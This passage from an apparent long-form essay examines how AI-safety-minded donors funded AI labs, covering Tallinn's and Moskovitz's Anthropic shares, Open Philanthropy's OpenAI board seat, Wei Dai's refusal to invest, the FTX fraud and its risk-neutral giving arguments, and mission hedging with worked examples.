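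Anthropic's first round valued the company at about $1 billion, according to Wei Dai, a computer scientist whom it invited to invest, so $1 million bought 0.1 percent. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that the market valued the company at $1.5 trillion when it listed, which would make 0.1 percent worth $1.5 billion. The real gain is smaller because Anthropic has issued many new shares since 2021, which reduces every earlier owner's percentage. If an early investor's percentage fell by three quarters, the $1 million would still have become $375 million.

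Tallinn's donations so far don't show a rise of that kind. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants grew from $16 million in 2022 to $41 million in 2024, but Tallinn put less than that into its main round in 2026. He has said about half his philanthropy doesn't appear on the fund's list, so his total for 2024 may have been nearer $80 million. Meanwhile, Anthropic's value had multiplied many times over.

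The gap exists because Tallinn couldn't easily sell. When someone on LessWrong asked him in 2025 whether he had taken any profit out of Anthropic, he replied that illiquidity was a big constraint on his giving and didn't mention taking any. He admitted that his policy of investing in start-ups and redistributing the gains "does not work too well" if transformative AI is very close. He had anticipated this problem in 2018, when he said that the human economy might well not survive the arrival of human-level AI, so there was no point in having the most money when money became meaningless.

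Much of the money safety groups have received from Tallinn therefore probably came from other assets. He told Kahn in 2020 that he kept most of his wealth in cryptocurrency, and in 2025 he named cryptocurrency prices as another limit on his grants. He did make money from his DeepMind stake, but not very much. The press reported that Google paid around $500 million for DeepMind, which would make 1 percent worth about $5 million.

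The listing in November 2026 should make it far easier for Tallinn to sell his shares. Later that month, Forbes.kz's *Как Anthropic сделала одного из своих первых инвесторов миллиардером* (2026) described how Anthropic had made one of its first investors a billionaire. If Tallinn now sells and donates on a large scale, the third justification could prove by far the strongest. Before the listing, though, the gains were mostly on paper.

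He has also become less sure about what safety grants achieve. He told Hsu in 2024 that nearly every advance in safety is immediately used to make AI more capable, since people who understand a model better can also improve it. By 2026 he was putting more effort into building public demand for regulation, after his attempts to persuade legislators had little success with the US administration.

### Open Philanthropy's seat on OpenAI's board

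Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, tried to influence OpenAI without buying shares. In March 2017 it recommended a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a nonprofit. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, would join OpenAI's board and oversee safety and governance with one other director. *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) stresses that the grant was not an investment and that Open Philanthropy owned no part of OpenAI. It could therefore make no profit to spend on safety. Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership rather than from the work the grant would fund.

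OpenAI had first asked about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy replied with this larger proposal. It wanted to be close to an organisation that was trying to build transformative AI, was advancing the state of the art and employed top researchers. Only OpenAI and DeepMind clearly met that description. Open Philanthropy thought that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over events than groups that worked only on reducing risk. Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week and to argue for careful study of future policy problems and for more alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend.

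The page also disclosed that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both researchers at OpenAI, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy had relied largely on its technical advisers, whom it didn't name at that point, to judge which labs were leading. The judgement was sound, as OpenAI's later success shows. But people with these ties would have found it hard to judge impartially whether OpenAI's leaders could be trusted, and whether a friend on the board could restrain them.

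Open Philanthropy said that it would later ask whether the partnership had changed anything concrete at OpenAI. The best account of what the board seat achieved comes from a former director of another AI company, Vicarious, who wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that they had reread the messages from 2016 and discussed them with Karnofsky. The writer said Karnofsky was "holding space for safety and governance concerns" and encouraged the other leaders to think about them. The writer wasn't sure what could legally be made public, and warned that it is hard to trace any board decision to one member. This account of useful conversations is plausible, but it doesn't include a decision that outsiders can check.

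The same writer dismissed the possibility that OpenAI would have failed to start without the grant. More likely, it would have run short of money earlier, then held its next fundraising and set up its for-profit company before 2019. In that case, the grant slightly delayed OpenAI's commercialization. The writer also recalled that Sam Altman seemed to be offering a friendly invitation to join in, rather than selling a board seat for money that OpenAI badly needed. This account weakens the charge that Open Philanthropy sped OpenAI up, but it also means that Karnofsky had little to bargain with.

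Another forum member objected that AI research depends on luck, and compared it to drawing balls from an urn. Suppose that each draw costs $1 million and has a 1 percent chance of producing a model impressive enough to attract huge investment. The effect of an extra $30 million then depends on how much OpenAI could already spend:

| Other money available | Chance of success without the grant | Chance with the grant |
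|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 26% |
| $100 million | 63% | 73% |
| $1 billion | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

OpenAI's original funders had promised up to $1 billion. If OpenAI could have drawn on all of that, the $30 million grant hardly mattered, but if the funders would have paid only part of it, the grant might have raised the odds noticeably. The 1 percent is a made-up figure that the forum member used only to illustrate the argument.

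Karnofsky left the board in 2021, citing a potential conflict of interest because Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, had helped to start Anthropic. Helen Toner, a former Open Philanthropy analyst, joined the board that year. In November 2023 she was among the directors who dismissed Altman. Most of the staff threatened to leave, Altman returned within days, and Toner lost her seat. The directors had the legal power to remove the chief executive but could not keep him out, so it seems unlikely that one director whose organisation had given $30 million could have forced much on OpenAI. Fortune (2025) reported that Karnofsky later went to work on safety at Anthropic, where his wife is president.

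### Moskovitz's Anthropic shares

Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune paid for the OpenAI grant, also invested in Anthropic's first round. Remmelt Ellen, a critic of the company who has supported research teams at a training programme called AI Safety Camp, writes that he did so on Karnofsky's advice. Moskovitz became a board observer, who can attend meetings but can't vote. (The cryptocurrency exchange FTX bought $500 million of non-voting shares about a year later.)

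In early 2025 Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna moved their stake in Anthropic to a nonprofit, so that they wouldn't profit personally from selling it. The New York Times reported the transfer on the day of Anthropic's listing, in an article that Matrice Jacobine (2026) quotes at length in *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*. The stake would now be worth billions of dollars. "Cari and I invested in Anthropic to promote safety, not racing", Moskovitz told the newspaper, and added that Anthropic and every other frontier lab should slow down.

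By giving up the shares, the couple removed an obvious reason to doubt what Moskovitz says about Anthropic, but some conflict remains because the nonprofit has more to spend if Anthropic does well. Their spokesman declined to name the nonprofit, so outsiders can't tell whether it has sold any shares or paid for any safety work. Moskovitz needed the proceeds less than Tallinn did, since he could already give hundreds of millions of dollars a year from his Facebook fortune. His investment therefore had to be justified mainly by influence over Anthropic, and he says the company is still moving too fast.

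### Wei Dai's refusal

Anthropic invited some effective altruists and members of the LessWrong community to invest in its first round. Wei Dai, who has written about AI risk since the field's early years, was invited and declined. He didn't want to suggest that starting another AI lab was a good idea, or that Anthropic's leaders were likely to be careful enough. He had formed his opinion of Amodei's views on safety from "The Big Blob of Compute", a private document Amodei wrote. He believed Anthropic wanted people like him as investors because their names would reassure others. He also expected that owning shares would bias what he thought and said about the company.

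Wei Dai considered a kinder explanation, that Anthropic wanted investors who would hold it to account. But as he remembers the terms, small investors would have bought in through a separate company whose manager held all the votes and wasn't known for worrying much about AI. Anthropic's side told him that start-ups often do this. He accepted that, but pointed out that Anthropic could also have let investors vote their own shares. If he remembers correctly, most of the safety-minded people who bought into that round got no formal voice.

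One LessWrong reader thought that he was being too strict. His money would have been trivial beside the other funding, the reader argued, and he could have invested and said publicly that he didn't endorse the company. Another reader gave four reasons to doubt this:

- Investors are much harder to replace in a company's first round than later, when everyone wants to buy.
- Much of Anthropic's early talent came because safety researchers seemed to approve of it, and more investment from them would have strengthened that impression.
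- Companies tend to shut openly critical investors out of later rounds.
- A shareholder who supports strict regulation may lose a fortune by it, and will also move among people who try to bring him round to the company's side.

Tallinn is a partial counterexample to the last two. He publicly criticised the labs while he owned shares in one of them, backed the call for a pause, and turned down a board seat for fear of a conflict of interest. Even the second reader thought that at least one investor in Anthropic had plausibly made the right choice, but that most had done nothing to offset these problems.

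Someone later asked Wei Dai whether he regretted missing a gain of about 350 times his money, given the good he could have done with it. He said no. He found it hard to identify people or projects he could trust not to make things worse, and he had often regretted his earlier attempts to direct resources to others. He thinks the donations would have to be at least "clearly net positive" to justify such an investment. His position is consistent, but it depends heavily on his pessimism about philanthropy. A donor who was confident of using the money well, and who agreed with Tallinn that venture capitalists would have bought the same shares, would have given up a great deal by refusing to invest.

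### Did safety investors speed up the race?

Ellen set out the case against these investors in a long 2025 post that he described as one-sided. In his account, the same thing happened three times. People who worried about AI supported DeepMind, and Google bought it. Altman and Elon Musk distrusted DeepMind under Google and founded OpenAI, which Open Philanthropy supported. Then the Amodeis came to distrust Altman and founded Anthropic, which Tallinn and Moskovitz supported. Each time, Ellen argues, the founders used their concern about safety to attract engineers and early money, then came to depend on large technology companies and competed on capability.

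What Tallinn told Hsu in 2026 supports part of this. He said that Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's head, once hoped to build a comfortable lead, then stop and use that lead to make the technology safe. Tallinn said the plan stopped working once OpenAI, and later Anthropic and xAI, existed, because no company was far enough ahead to pause. Tallinn himself had helped to create one of those competitors. It is uncertain whether DeepMind would have stopped, or whether Google would have let it.

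Much of Ellen's evidence is about what Anthropic's founders did before they left OpenAI. Dario Amodei co-led the team that built GPT-2 and GPT-3, the language models that preceded ChatGPT, and pushed to scale them up quickly. Ellen guesses that OpenAI's existence brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years. If he is right, Open Philanthropy bears more responsibility than Anthropic's investors, because its money reached OpenAI during that work. The investors bought into Anthropic only after GPT-3 was out.

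Ellen also criticizes Anthropic itself. He cites a pitch to investors, leaked in April 2023, for a model ten times as capable as the best then available, on which the company expected to spend $1 billion over 18 months. He also lists products in which Anthropic got ahead of OpenAI, such as an AI agent that could operate a computer, released in October 2024. He grants that none of these products was a major advance on the state of the art and that Anthropic had released models less recklessly than OpenAI, but argues that less reckless "is still reckless".

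Ellen and Tallinn came closer to agreement in the post's comments. Ellen had argued that Anthropic would have struggled to start without Tallinn and Moskovitz. After Tallinn replied, Ellen accepted that venture capitalists were probably interested enough by 2021 to supply a few hundred million dollars anyway. Tallinn accepted that naming safety-minded investors might have helped Anthropic to recruit its first staff. He said that he had hesitated at the time about signalling approval and had discussed the investment with Yudkowsky. He doesn't think the world would obviously be better if he had refused to invest.

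The money, then, was probably easy to replace, but the endorsement was much harder to replace. A venture firm could have paid for the same computers, but it couldn't have assured worried researchers that people who shared their fears trusted the founders. Ellen suggested that investors should publish their concerns before buying into a company that they think may do more harm than good, if their reason for investing is that others would do so anyway. Engineers could then consider the warning before applying for jobs.

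### One investor's choice as a policy

Tallinn also conceded to his critics that there is a weakness in the usual defence of investments like his, that somebody else would buy the shares if he alone stayed out. Other people who worry about AI are making the same decision for much the same reasons. If they all reason as he does, it may make more sense to consider what would happen if all of them stayed out.

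Suppose ten safety-minded investors each supply a tenth of a company's first round. Each can truthfully say that the company would easily replace their share. But if all ten refuse, the founders have to raise the whole round from strangers and explain to the researchers they want to hire why nobody in their own community would invest.

Philosophers and AI researchers have developed this idea into functional decision theory, under which people should choose as if they were deciding for everyone who reasons the same way. Tallinn wrote that by this reasoning the criticism of his investments was fair, and he noted that Moskovitz and the Future of Life Institute followed policies much like his. But he didn't think this settled the matter. If venture capitalists would have funded all of Anthropic's first round, the company would have had plenty of money even after a joint refusal to invest, although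 the founders would have lost the endorsement.

Tallinn had cited Wei Dai's refusal as an example of the argument, but Wei Dai did not accept the credit. He had developed a closely related theory himself, and said that, given the state of the research, he was very confused about how to apply it in practice. His best guess was that hardly anyone's decisions are linked in the way the argument requires. People differ in their attitudes to risk, their ethics and their intuitions about AI, so one person may be deciding for little more than copies of themselves in other possible universes. Another commenter added that the argument could influence only people who already believed in it.

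Wei Dai said that he relied on ordinary game theory and common-sense ethics instead. Those are enough to support his reasons for refusing. For example, an engineer who sees a respected critic of AI buy shares in a lab may apply for a job there, whether or not the two reason alike.

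## Sam Bankman-Fried, FTX and the argument for taking very large risks

William MacAskill met Sam Bankman-Fried, then an undergraduate at MIT, and persuaded him to earn to give. Bankman-Fried joined Jane Street, a trading firm. In autumn 2017 he and Tara Mac Aulay founded Alameda Research, a cryptocurrency trading firm. Mac Aulay was a former chief executive of the Centre for Effective Altruism, which MacAskill had co-founded. TIME's *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried* (2023) describes Alameda as an effective altruist project from the start. The founders planned to donate half of the profits, and nearly all of the first employees were effective altruists.

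The people who supplied the early capital were too. Luke Ding, a former currency trader, invested $6 million, and Jaan Tallinn lent Alameda Ether worth $110 million. TIME's sources said that without such donors, Alameda would have needed months to raise close to that sum and would never have got terms as good.

The staff soon fell out with Bankman-Fried. Naia Bouscal, a software engineer at Alameda, told TIME that "we didn't know how much money we actually had". In April 2018 four executives met Bankman-Fried, offered to buy him out and threatened to resign if he refused. In a document they had prepared for the meeting, they accused him of misreporting numbers and failing to tell investors about poor results. He refused the offer, and the four left along with about half of the firm's 30 employees.

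Bankman-Fried rebuilt Alameda with a few close allies, and in the spring of 2019 he started FTX, an exchange where customers deposited money to trade cryptocurrencies. By 2022 he was the biggest single source of funding committed to effective altruist and longtermist projects, according to 80,000 Hours. That year he launched the FTX Future Fund, led by the philosopher Nick Beckstead, which gave away more than $160 million in under nine months. AI was at the top of the fund's list of causes, according to the blog post *Risk neutrality in EA* (2022), but the fund also paid for work on pandemics and effective altruism, so only part of the $160 million went to AI safety. About $33 million went to organisations connected to MacAskill, who advised the fund without pay.

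In November 2022 details of Alameda's balance sheet leaked, customers rushed to withdraw their deposits, and FTX could not pay them. It filed for bankruptcy with more than $8 billion of customers' money missing. Prosecutors said that since 2019 Bankman-Fried had spent deposits on Alameda's trades, his own investments, political donations and gifts to charity. In November 2023 a jury convicted him on seven counts of fraud and money laundering, and he is serving a 25-year sentence.

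### Why a donor might gamble more than an investor

Effective altruists had argued for years that people who plan to give their money away should accept more financial risk than people who plan to spend it. Carl Shulman made this case in 80,000 Hours' *Salary or startup?* (2012), using the example of an imaginary Google engineer deciding whether to start a company.

Shulman used data on thousands of American start-ups that had raised venture capital. Their founding teams made $9.2 million on average from their shares, but two thirds of the teams made less than $1 million. Someone who wants the money for himself should discount that average heavily, because each extra million improves his life less than the one before. If an extra dollar becomes worth a quarter as much to him each time his wealth doubles, the gamble is worth only as much to him as a guaranteed $0.9 million. A donor's tenth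 vaccine, however, protects a child who matters as much as the first. If Sam plans to give the winnings away, he can value the start-up at close to its full $9.2 million.

According to Shulman, Sam can treat a one-in-ten chance of giving $10,000 as equal to a certain $1,000 only while his gifts are small compared with everything else the cause receives. In that case, other donors have already paid for the best projects, and Sam's money pays for projects of much the same quality whether he gives $1,000 or $10,000.

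Tomasik (2013) considered what happens when the condition fails. A new charity with few funders may close if one of them goes bankrupt, and it can't grow fast enough to use a sudden windfall. A very rich donor also runs out of projects they know well and has to rely on staff who choose differently. Tomasik guessed that $1 billion would do at most 300 to 500 times as much good as $1 million. If the figure is 400, a one-in-500 chance of $1 billion does less expected good than a certain $1 million, although its expected dollar value is twice as high.

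Donors also tend to lose money at the same time. Tomasik credits Paul Christiano, the OpenAI researcher who advised Open Philanthropy, with observing that charities run short of money when the stock market falls, so each remaining dollar does more good. Even a small donor therefore has reason to be wary of a bet that fails whenever other donors' bets fail. In 2022 the prices of cryptocurrencies and of shares in Meta, Facebook's parent company, both collapsed, so effective altruism's two largest fortunes shrank together.

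Bankman-Fried was a small donor when he started Alameda, so leaving a good salary for a risky company fitted Shulman's argument. By 2022 he had become the largest prospective donor in his field, so the argument no longer applied to him.

### A billion for certain, or a tenth of a chance of fifteen

In April 2022, 80,000 Hours published an interview with Bankman-Fried by Rob Wiblin, its head of research. Wiblin wrote in the introduction that a donor should prefer a 10 percent chance of giving $15 billion over a guaranteed $1 billion, and called this approach "totally rational". After FTX collapsed, he withdrew the phrase in *Clarifications on diminishing returns and risk aversion in giving* (Wiblin, 2022). He said that he had oversimplified and had never believed donors should be completely indifferent to risk at that scale.

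The gamble is worth taking only if $15 billion does at least ten times as much good as $1 billion, which means the extra $14 billion must do, on average, at least 64 percent as much good per dollar as the first billion. Wiblin expected $15 billion to multiply the money going to Bankman-Fried's favourite causes by between two and five, which implies that other donors were supplying between $3.75 billion and $15 billion. If every doubling of a field's budget adds the same amount of good, the gamble is slightly better when others supply $15 billion, but the certain $1 billion does nearly 50 percent more good than the gamble when they supply $3.75 billion. The two options are equal when others supply about $11.5 billion.

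Wiblin leaned towards the certain billion, though he would still have taken a 10 percent chance of $15 million over a certain $1 million. One reader disagreed about the billions and suggested that a rich enough field could buy a large stake in the chipmaker TSMC. Wiblin replied that a controlling stake would tie up more than $200 billion, on the order of 100 times what anyone had yet spent on targeted work to align AI.

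He thought another omission was at least as serious. Once a foundation exists, people build organisations and careers that depend on the money they expect from it. If the founder gambles the whole endowment and loses, those people are left with half-finished work, which can be worse than if the foundation had never opened.

### Tyler Cowen's double-or-nothing game

The economist Tyler Cowen had tested Bankman-Fried's views on risk with a much larger bet. In *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism* (2022), a Conversations with Tyler episode recorded that January, Cowen asked whether he would play, and keep playing, a game with a 51 percent chance of creating a second Earth and a 49 percent chance of making everything disappear. Bankman-Fried asked whether the two Earths would be truly separate, and then accepted. Cowen suggested that he would end up with nothing. Bankman-Fried answered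 that he might instead reach "an enormously valuable existence".

Each round multiplies the expected amount of value by 1.02 (0.51 × 2), so ten rounds raise it by about 22 percent. But the player has to win all ten to have anything left, and the chance of that is about 1 in 840 (0.51¹⁰). A player who wins all ten ends up with 1,024 Earths.

Shulman's argument does not support this bet. A small donor can afford to lose because other people will go on funding the cause, but if the whole world is lost, nobody is left to continue. Bankman-Fried relied on a different principle. He told Cowen that he was a fairly pure utilitarian in the tradition of Jeremy Bentham, for whom only total happiness counts, and that such a person should be neutral about risks to that total. Someone who accepts this principle can accept the bet without contradiction, though many people would see that as a reason to reject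 the principle.

With money, the strategy fails even by utilitarian standards. A donor who starts with $1 million and plays ten rounds has a 0.12 percent chance of ending up with about $1 billion. On Tomasik's most generous estimate, that would do 500 times as much good as the original million. The good he can expect to do therefore falls by about 40 percent (0.0012 × 500 = 0.6), even though his expected wealth rises.

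In 1956, John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, published what is now gamblers' standard rule for repeated favourable bets. The Kelly rule is to stake the share of one's wealth that makes it grow fastest in the long run. For the 51 percent bet, this means choosing the share *f* that maximises 0.51 × ln(1 + *f*) + 0.49 × ln(1 − *f*). That share is the chance of winning minus the chance of losing, or 2 percent.

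| Share of wealth staked each time | Average wealth after 1,000 bets | Median wealth after 1,000 bets |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.5 times the start | 1.2 times the start |
| 4% | 2.2 times | 1.0 times |
| 10% | 7.4 times | 0.05 times |
| 100% | about 400 million times | nothing |

The average result keeps rising with the stake because a few players win very large sums, but the typical player does worse and worse once the stake passes 2 percent. A donor who cares only about the average and thinks every dollar does equal good therefore has a reason to stake everything. Donors who expect each extra dollar to do less good than the last should stay much closer to the Kelly stake.

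Caroline Ellison, who later ran Alameda, wrote on her Tumblr blog in 2021 that most people avoid such bets because they don't want to lose all their money, and joked that these people were "lame and not EAs". In the month of the sentencing, Cowen reprinted his exchange with Bankman-Fried in Marginal Revolution's *Be careful what you announce about your expected value maximization* (2024).

### The customers' money

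None of this reasoning justifies betting with other people's money. A founder who bets his own fortune may disappoint the charities he would have funded, but FTX's customers lost deposits they had never agreed to risk, and they would have received none of the winnings. Wiblin made the same distinction in his post, writing that if the news reports were accurate, the risk-taking at FTX was immoral in itself, and not just a coin flip that had gone badly.

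Bankman-Fried's philosophy may still have made the fraud easier. Ellison testified at his trial that Bankman-Fried did not think rules against lying and stealing fitted into utilitarianism. Someone who weighs customers' deposits against future good has little reason to leave them alone except the chance of being caught. MacAskill said after the collapse that effective altruists had stressed honesty and common-sense moral limits for years, and 80,000 Hours had advised against harmful careers since 2017. One forum member answered that a mostly effective altruist group had committed the fraud, partly on the basis of the movement's style of reasoning, and that effective altruists accounted for more than a tenth of the largest financial frauds in history. That share is weak evidence because the list is so short that it rests on one or two cases.

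In October 2024 a court approved a plan to repay FTX's customers in full (Fortune, 2024). The repayment doesn't show that the bets were sound. *FTX may be able to repay all customers and creditors* (Axios, 2024) attributes the recovery to better records, a huge rebound in cryptocurrency prices and FTX's shares in Anthropic. The court also fixed claims at November 2022 prices, so a customer who had held one bitcoin got back its dollar value near the bottom of the market and missed the rebound.

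### What the collapse cost AI safety

The Future Fund's staff resigned within days of the first reports and warned that the fund probably could not honour many of its grants. Researchers who had left jobs or hired people because they had been promised grants had to find the money elsewhere.

Groups that had already received grants could also lose the money. When a company goes bankrupt, the managers of its estate can sue to recover gifts it made while insolvent, even from charities that knew of no wrongdoing. This is called a clawback. Effective Ventures, the parent organisation of the Centre for Effective Altruism and 80,000 Hours, settled with the FTX estate in December 2023. Its British and American charities paid the estate a total of $26.8 million, equal to everything they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. Effective Ventures also had legal bills.

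FTX's Anthropic shares were worth far more than any of its grants. FTX and Alameda paid $500 million for them when Anthropic was valued at $3.4 billion. According to the American Bankruptcy Institute, the stake was about 7.8 percent when a judge allowed FTX's bankruptcy estate to sell it. The estate sold two thirds of the shares in the spring of 2024 for about $880 million, according to DatacenterDynamics. The largest buyer was a fund owned by the government of Abu Dhabi, and the second largest was Jane Street. About two months later the estate sold the rest for $452 million, which Bitcoinist says brought the total to about $1.3 billion.

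The stake would have been worth nearly $60 billion when Anthropic listed at $1.5 trillion, even if new share issues had halved the estate's percentage after 2024. That is more than 35 times what donors are expected to give AI safety nonprofits in 2026. However, this comparison is too favorable to Bankman-Fried, because the shares belonged to the creditors and a bankruptcy estate should not hold a start-up for years in the hope of a better price.

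The investment was also the clearest way FTX affected AI development. It was four times as large as the round that Tallinn had led and three times as large as the Future Fund's total giving. The shares carried no votes, so Bankman-Fried got no formal say in how Anthropic used the money.

### What effective altruist leaders had heard

TIME reports that in 2018 and 2019 Mac Aulay and others warned three of the movement's leaders, MacAskill, Beckstead and Holden Karnofsky, that Bankman-Fried was dishonest, had taken sole ownership of Alameda despite promising otherwise, and had inappropriate relationships with subordinates. Trustees of the Centre for Effective Altruism considered the allegations in 2018 and took no action, according to Semafor's *Effective Altruism group debated Sam Bankman-Fried’s ethics in 2018* (2022). Bankman-Fried sat on the board of the Centre's American arm until 2019.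 In 2022 Elon Musk, who was buying Twitter, asked MacAskill whether he vouched for Bankman-Fried, and MacAskill replied "Very much so!"

In *Personal reflections on FTX* (2024), MacAskill wrote that he had heard Bankman-Fried was reckless, managed people badly and preferred to double down rather than accept a lower return. He thought the split at Alameda was a dispute about whether the firm was well run. The investor closest to the dispute kept some money in Alameda, and although those who left had expected the firm to fail, it made a fortune. By 2022 some of its former critics were trading on FTX or advising the Future Fund. One of them later wrote that Bankman-Fried had "comprehensively won on our biggest concrete disagreements" and that saying anything worse about him would have felt like refusing to learn from events.

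A reader pointed out that MacAskill's list contained only complaints about competence, whereas TIME's sources said they had raised ethical concerns with him directly. Another reader gave no weight to the critics' return, because anyone who stayed close to FTX also stayed close to its money. A person who had worked with MacAskill similarly told TIME that nobody would have given Bankman-Fried another chance if he hadn't been so rich.

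*Some Comments on the Recent FTX TIME Article*, by a former Alameda employee, points out that those who left Alameda in 2018 did so before FTX existed, so they couldn't have known first-hand how the two companies would deal with each other when judging whether fraud was likely. One forum member came closer than most to predicting what happened. In November 2021 this person estimated a 10 percent annual risk that FTX's customers would lose money, with hacks and bad investments in mind. The forum member cut the estimate to 5 percent the following March, and later lost some savings in the bankruptcy. They had also advised against putting FTX's name on the Future Fund, and had told a colleague about several worries, most of which the colleague forgot.

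The leaders had less excuse for failing to investigate. An accusation that a major donor lies to his investors is a good reason to ask for independent checks before promoting him, even if nobody suspects theft. The Centre for Effective Altruism had promised such checks in early 2021, after American prosecutors charged another of its cryptocurrency donors, Ben Delo, over weak controls against money laundering. It said it had hired a firm to research anyone who gave more than $20,000 a year. The public has never learned whether anyone did this research on Bankman-Fried, or what they found.

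### Reforms, and what critics still wanted

Effective Ventures commissioned the law firm Mintz to investigate its relationship with FTX. The firm held dozens of interviews, read a very large number of internal messages and files, and found no evidence that staff, project leaders or trustees had known about the crime. Effective Ventures tightened its checks on donors, hired more lawyers and began to turn 80,000 Hours, the Centre and its other projects into independent organisations, so that a single scandal would be less likely to endanger them all.

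It did not publish the report, citing confidentiality and legal privilege. MacAskill stayed silent for almost a year and a half, at first on his own lawyers' advice and then because Mintz thought his statements could influence other witnesses. Some forum members considered this prudent. Others wanted a fuller inquiry, because they thought the most important question was what leaders did with the warnings, and Mintz's published finding concerned only knowledge of crime. One commenter said that effective altruists would look guiltier the more they declared their innocence without evidence that outsiders could trust.

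### Caroline Ellison's new job

In May 2026 the law firm Fenwick & West agreed to pay $54 million to people who had lost money through FTX, according to Bloomberg Law's *Fenwick & West to Pay $54 Million in FTX Collapse Settlement* (2026).

In September, the funding platform Manifund reopened the argument among effective altruists by announcing that it had hired Ellison, who had pleaded guilty, testified against Bankman-Fried and served time in prison. In *Caroline Ellison has joined Manifund*, Chen and Carol (2026) explain that she had started a trial period in July and had dealt with users as "Carol", the pseudonym that also appears on the post. Austin Chen wrote that he believed in redemption, felt indebted to the Future Fund for money it had given his earlier company, and needed capable staff. Ellison had already built a tool that found misrecorded five- and six-figure transactions in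 Manifund's database. She wrote that she was deeply sorry and understood why people might not want to work with her.

Cate Hall, an early commenter, called the decision "truly terrible judgment" and predicted that it would damage other effective altruist groups. Another commenter pointed out that most of Chen's reasons were personal, and asked whether Manifund had considered anyone else. The pseudonym is harder to defend than the hire. An offender who has served her sentence has to work somewhere, and Manifund publishes its finances and code, so outsiders can check much of her work. But for two months the pseudonym denied users who might have objected to dealing with her the chance to do so. Chen apologised for what he called a minor deception, but said he still endorsed it.

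Critics now cite FTX in arguments about the AI industry. Torres (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, connects MacAskill's career advice to Bankman-Fried and then to the billions that Anthropic's listing would bring to the movement. Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) opens with a photograph of Ellison and argues that the movement mostly pays its own members. On December 5 Fortune published Scharpf (2026), *How Silicon Valley uses 'effective altruism' for moral laundering*, under a picture of Bankman-Fried. Anthropic's employees earned their shares and took nobody's deposits, so the comparison with fraud is unfair to them. The comparison is more reasonable for the recipients, who again expect very large sums from a few people in one volatile industry and who failed to question the last such donor while he was paying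 them.

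## Buying AI stocks so that money is there when the danger is greatest

A donor who fears rapid progress in AI can buy shares that should gain value if it happens. This is a form of mission hedging, which means holding assets that gain value when the problem a donor works on gets worse. If the hedge works, the donor will have the most money to give when donations do the most good.

The economist Brigitte Roth Tran introduced the term "mission hedging" in *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?*, a 2017 working paper for the Federal Reserve Board whose final version appeared in an economics journal in 2019. She asked how much a foundation should invest in a company whose business it exists to fight. Most foundations either refuse to own such companies or let their money managers ignore the mission. Roth Tran argued that a foundation may do better by buying more of the shares than an ordinary investor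 would. A lung cancer charity, for example, could buy tobacco shares. If smoking increases, the shares should rise, and the charity can pay for more campaigns against smoking.

In her model, a foundation invests its endowment, an unexpected event changes both the value of the investments and the severity of the problem, and the foundation then spends what it has. Let *V* be the good that one more dollar does at that point, and let *d* be the return on a new asset minus the return on the one it replaces. Moving a dollar into the new asset changes the expected good by

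E(*V*) × E(*d*) + Cov(*V*, *d*)

The first term is the difference in average returns multiplied by the average value of a dollar. The second term is positive if the new asset pays more when a dollar does more good. If the second term is large enough, the foundation should accept a lower average return.

A dollar sometimes does more good when a problem is worse, and Roth Tran describes two such cases. In the first, the harm accelerates, as when developers destroy the last part of a species' habitat. In the second, the remedy works in proportion to the problem, so an advertisement that persuades one smoker in a hundred to quit helps more people when more people smoke.

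In 2018 effective altruists applied the idea to their own causes. An animal charity might own shares in meat companies, and a donor worried about AI might own shares in technology companies. They also extended the idea to careers, since someone who works at an AI company can blow the whistle if it is about to do something dangerous. They said the investment must not make the problem worse, which is easier to ensure on the stock market than in a start-up, and that the company should ideally be a cause of the problem, so that its fortunes closely track it. Critics doubted that the idea suited AI, because a scandal at an AI company might increase the need for safety work while lowering the share price.

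### A worked example

Suppose that fast and slow AI progress are equally likely, and that at any given budget, a dollar does three times as much for safety if progress is fast.

| | Fast progress | Slow progress |
|---|---|---|
| Value of $1 in an index fund | $1.20 | $1.20 |
| Value of $1 in AI stock | $2.00 | $0.30 |
| Relative need for money | 3 | 1 |

The AI stock pays $1.15 on average, less than the index fund. A donor who puts a share *x* of each dollar into it ends up with 1.2 + 0.8*x* in the fast world and 1.2 − 0.9*x* in the slow one. Assume logarithmic returns, meaning that every doubling of the budget adds the same amount of good.

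A donor who ignores the difference in need maximises

0.5 × ln(1.2 + 0.8*x*) + 0.5 × ln(1.2 − 0.9*x*)

At *x* = 0 the slope is 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.9) / 1.2, which is negative. It becomes more negative as *x* rises, so this donor buys no AI stock.

A donor who counts the difference in need maximises

3 × ln(1.2 + 0.8*x*) + ln(1.2 − 0.9*x*)

The best share is the one at which the slope is zero:

1. 2.4 / (1.2 + 0.8*x*) = 0.9 / (1.2 − 0.9*x*)
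2. 2.88 − 2.16*x* = 1.08 + 0.72*x*
3. *x* = 1.8 / 2.88 = 0.625

The second donor puts 62.5 percent into AI stock and ends up with $1.70 in the fast world or $0.64 in the slow one. The average is $1.17, 3 cents less than the first donor gets, but the second donor does as much expected good as the first would with 11 percent more money in both worlds. The calculation uses the Kelly rule, with each world weighted by need as well as by probability.

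The answer depends heavily on how much more a dollar is worth in the fast world:

| Value of a dollar in the fast world, relative to the slow one | Share in AI stock |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0% |
| 1.5 | 20% |
| 2 | 39% |
| 3 | 62.5% |
| 5 | 86% |

### Dickens's model

The donor in the example can choose only between two investments and knows how AI stock will do in each world. Michael Dickens, an effective altruist who writes about investing, built a more general model and applied it to AI. In *Philanthropists Probably Shouldn't Mission-Hedge AI Progress* (2022), he considered three assets: a "legacy" asset that the donor already holds and wants to sell, such as shares in one company; the diversified portfolio with the best return for its risk; and a hedge, such as a basket of AI companies.

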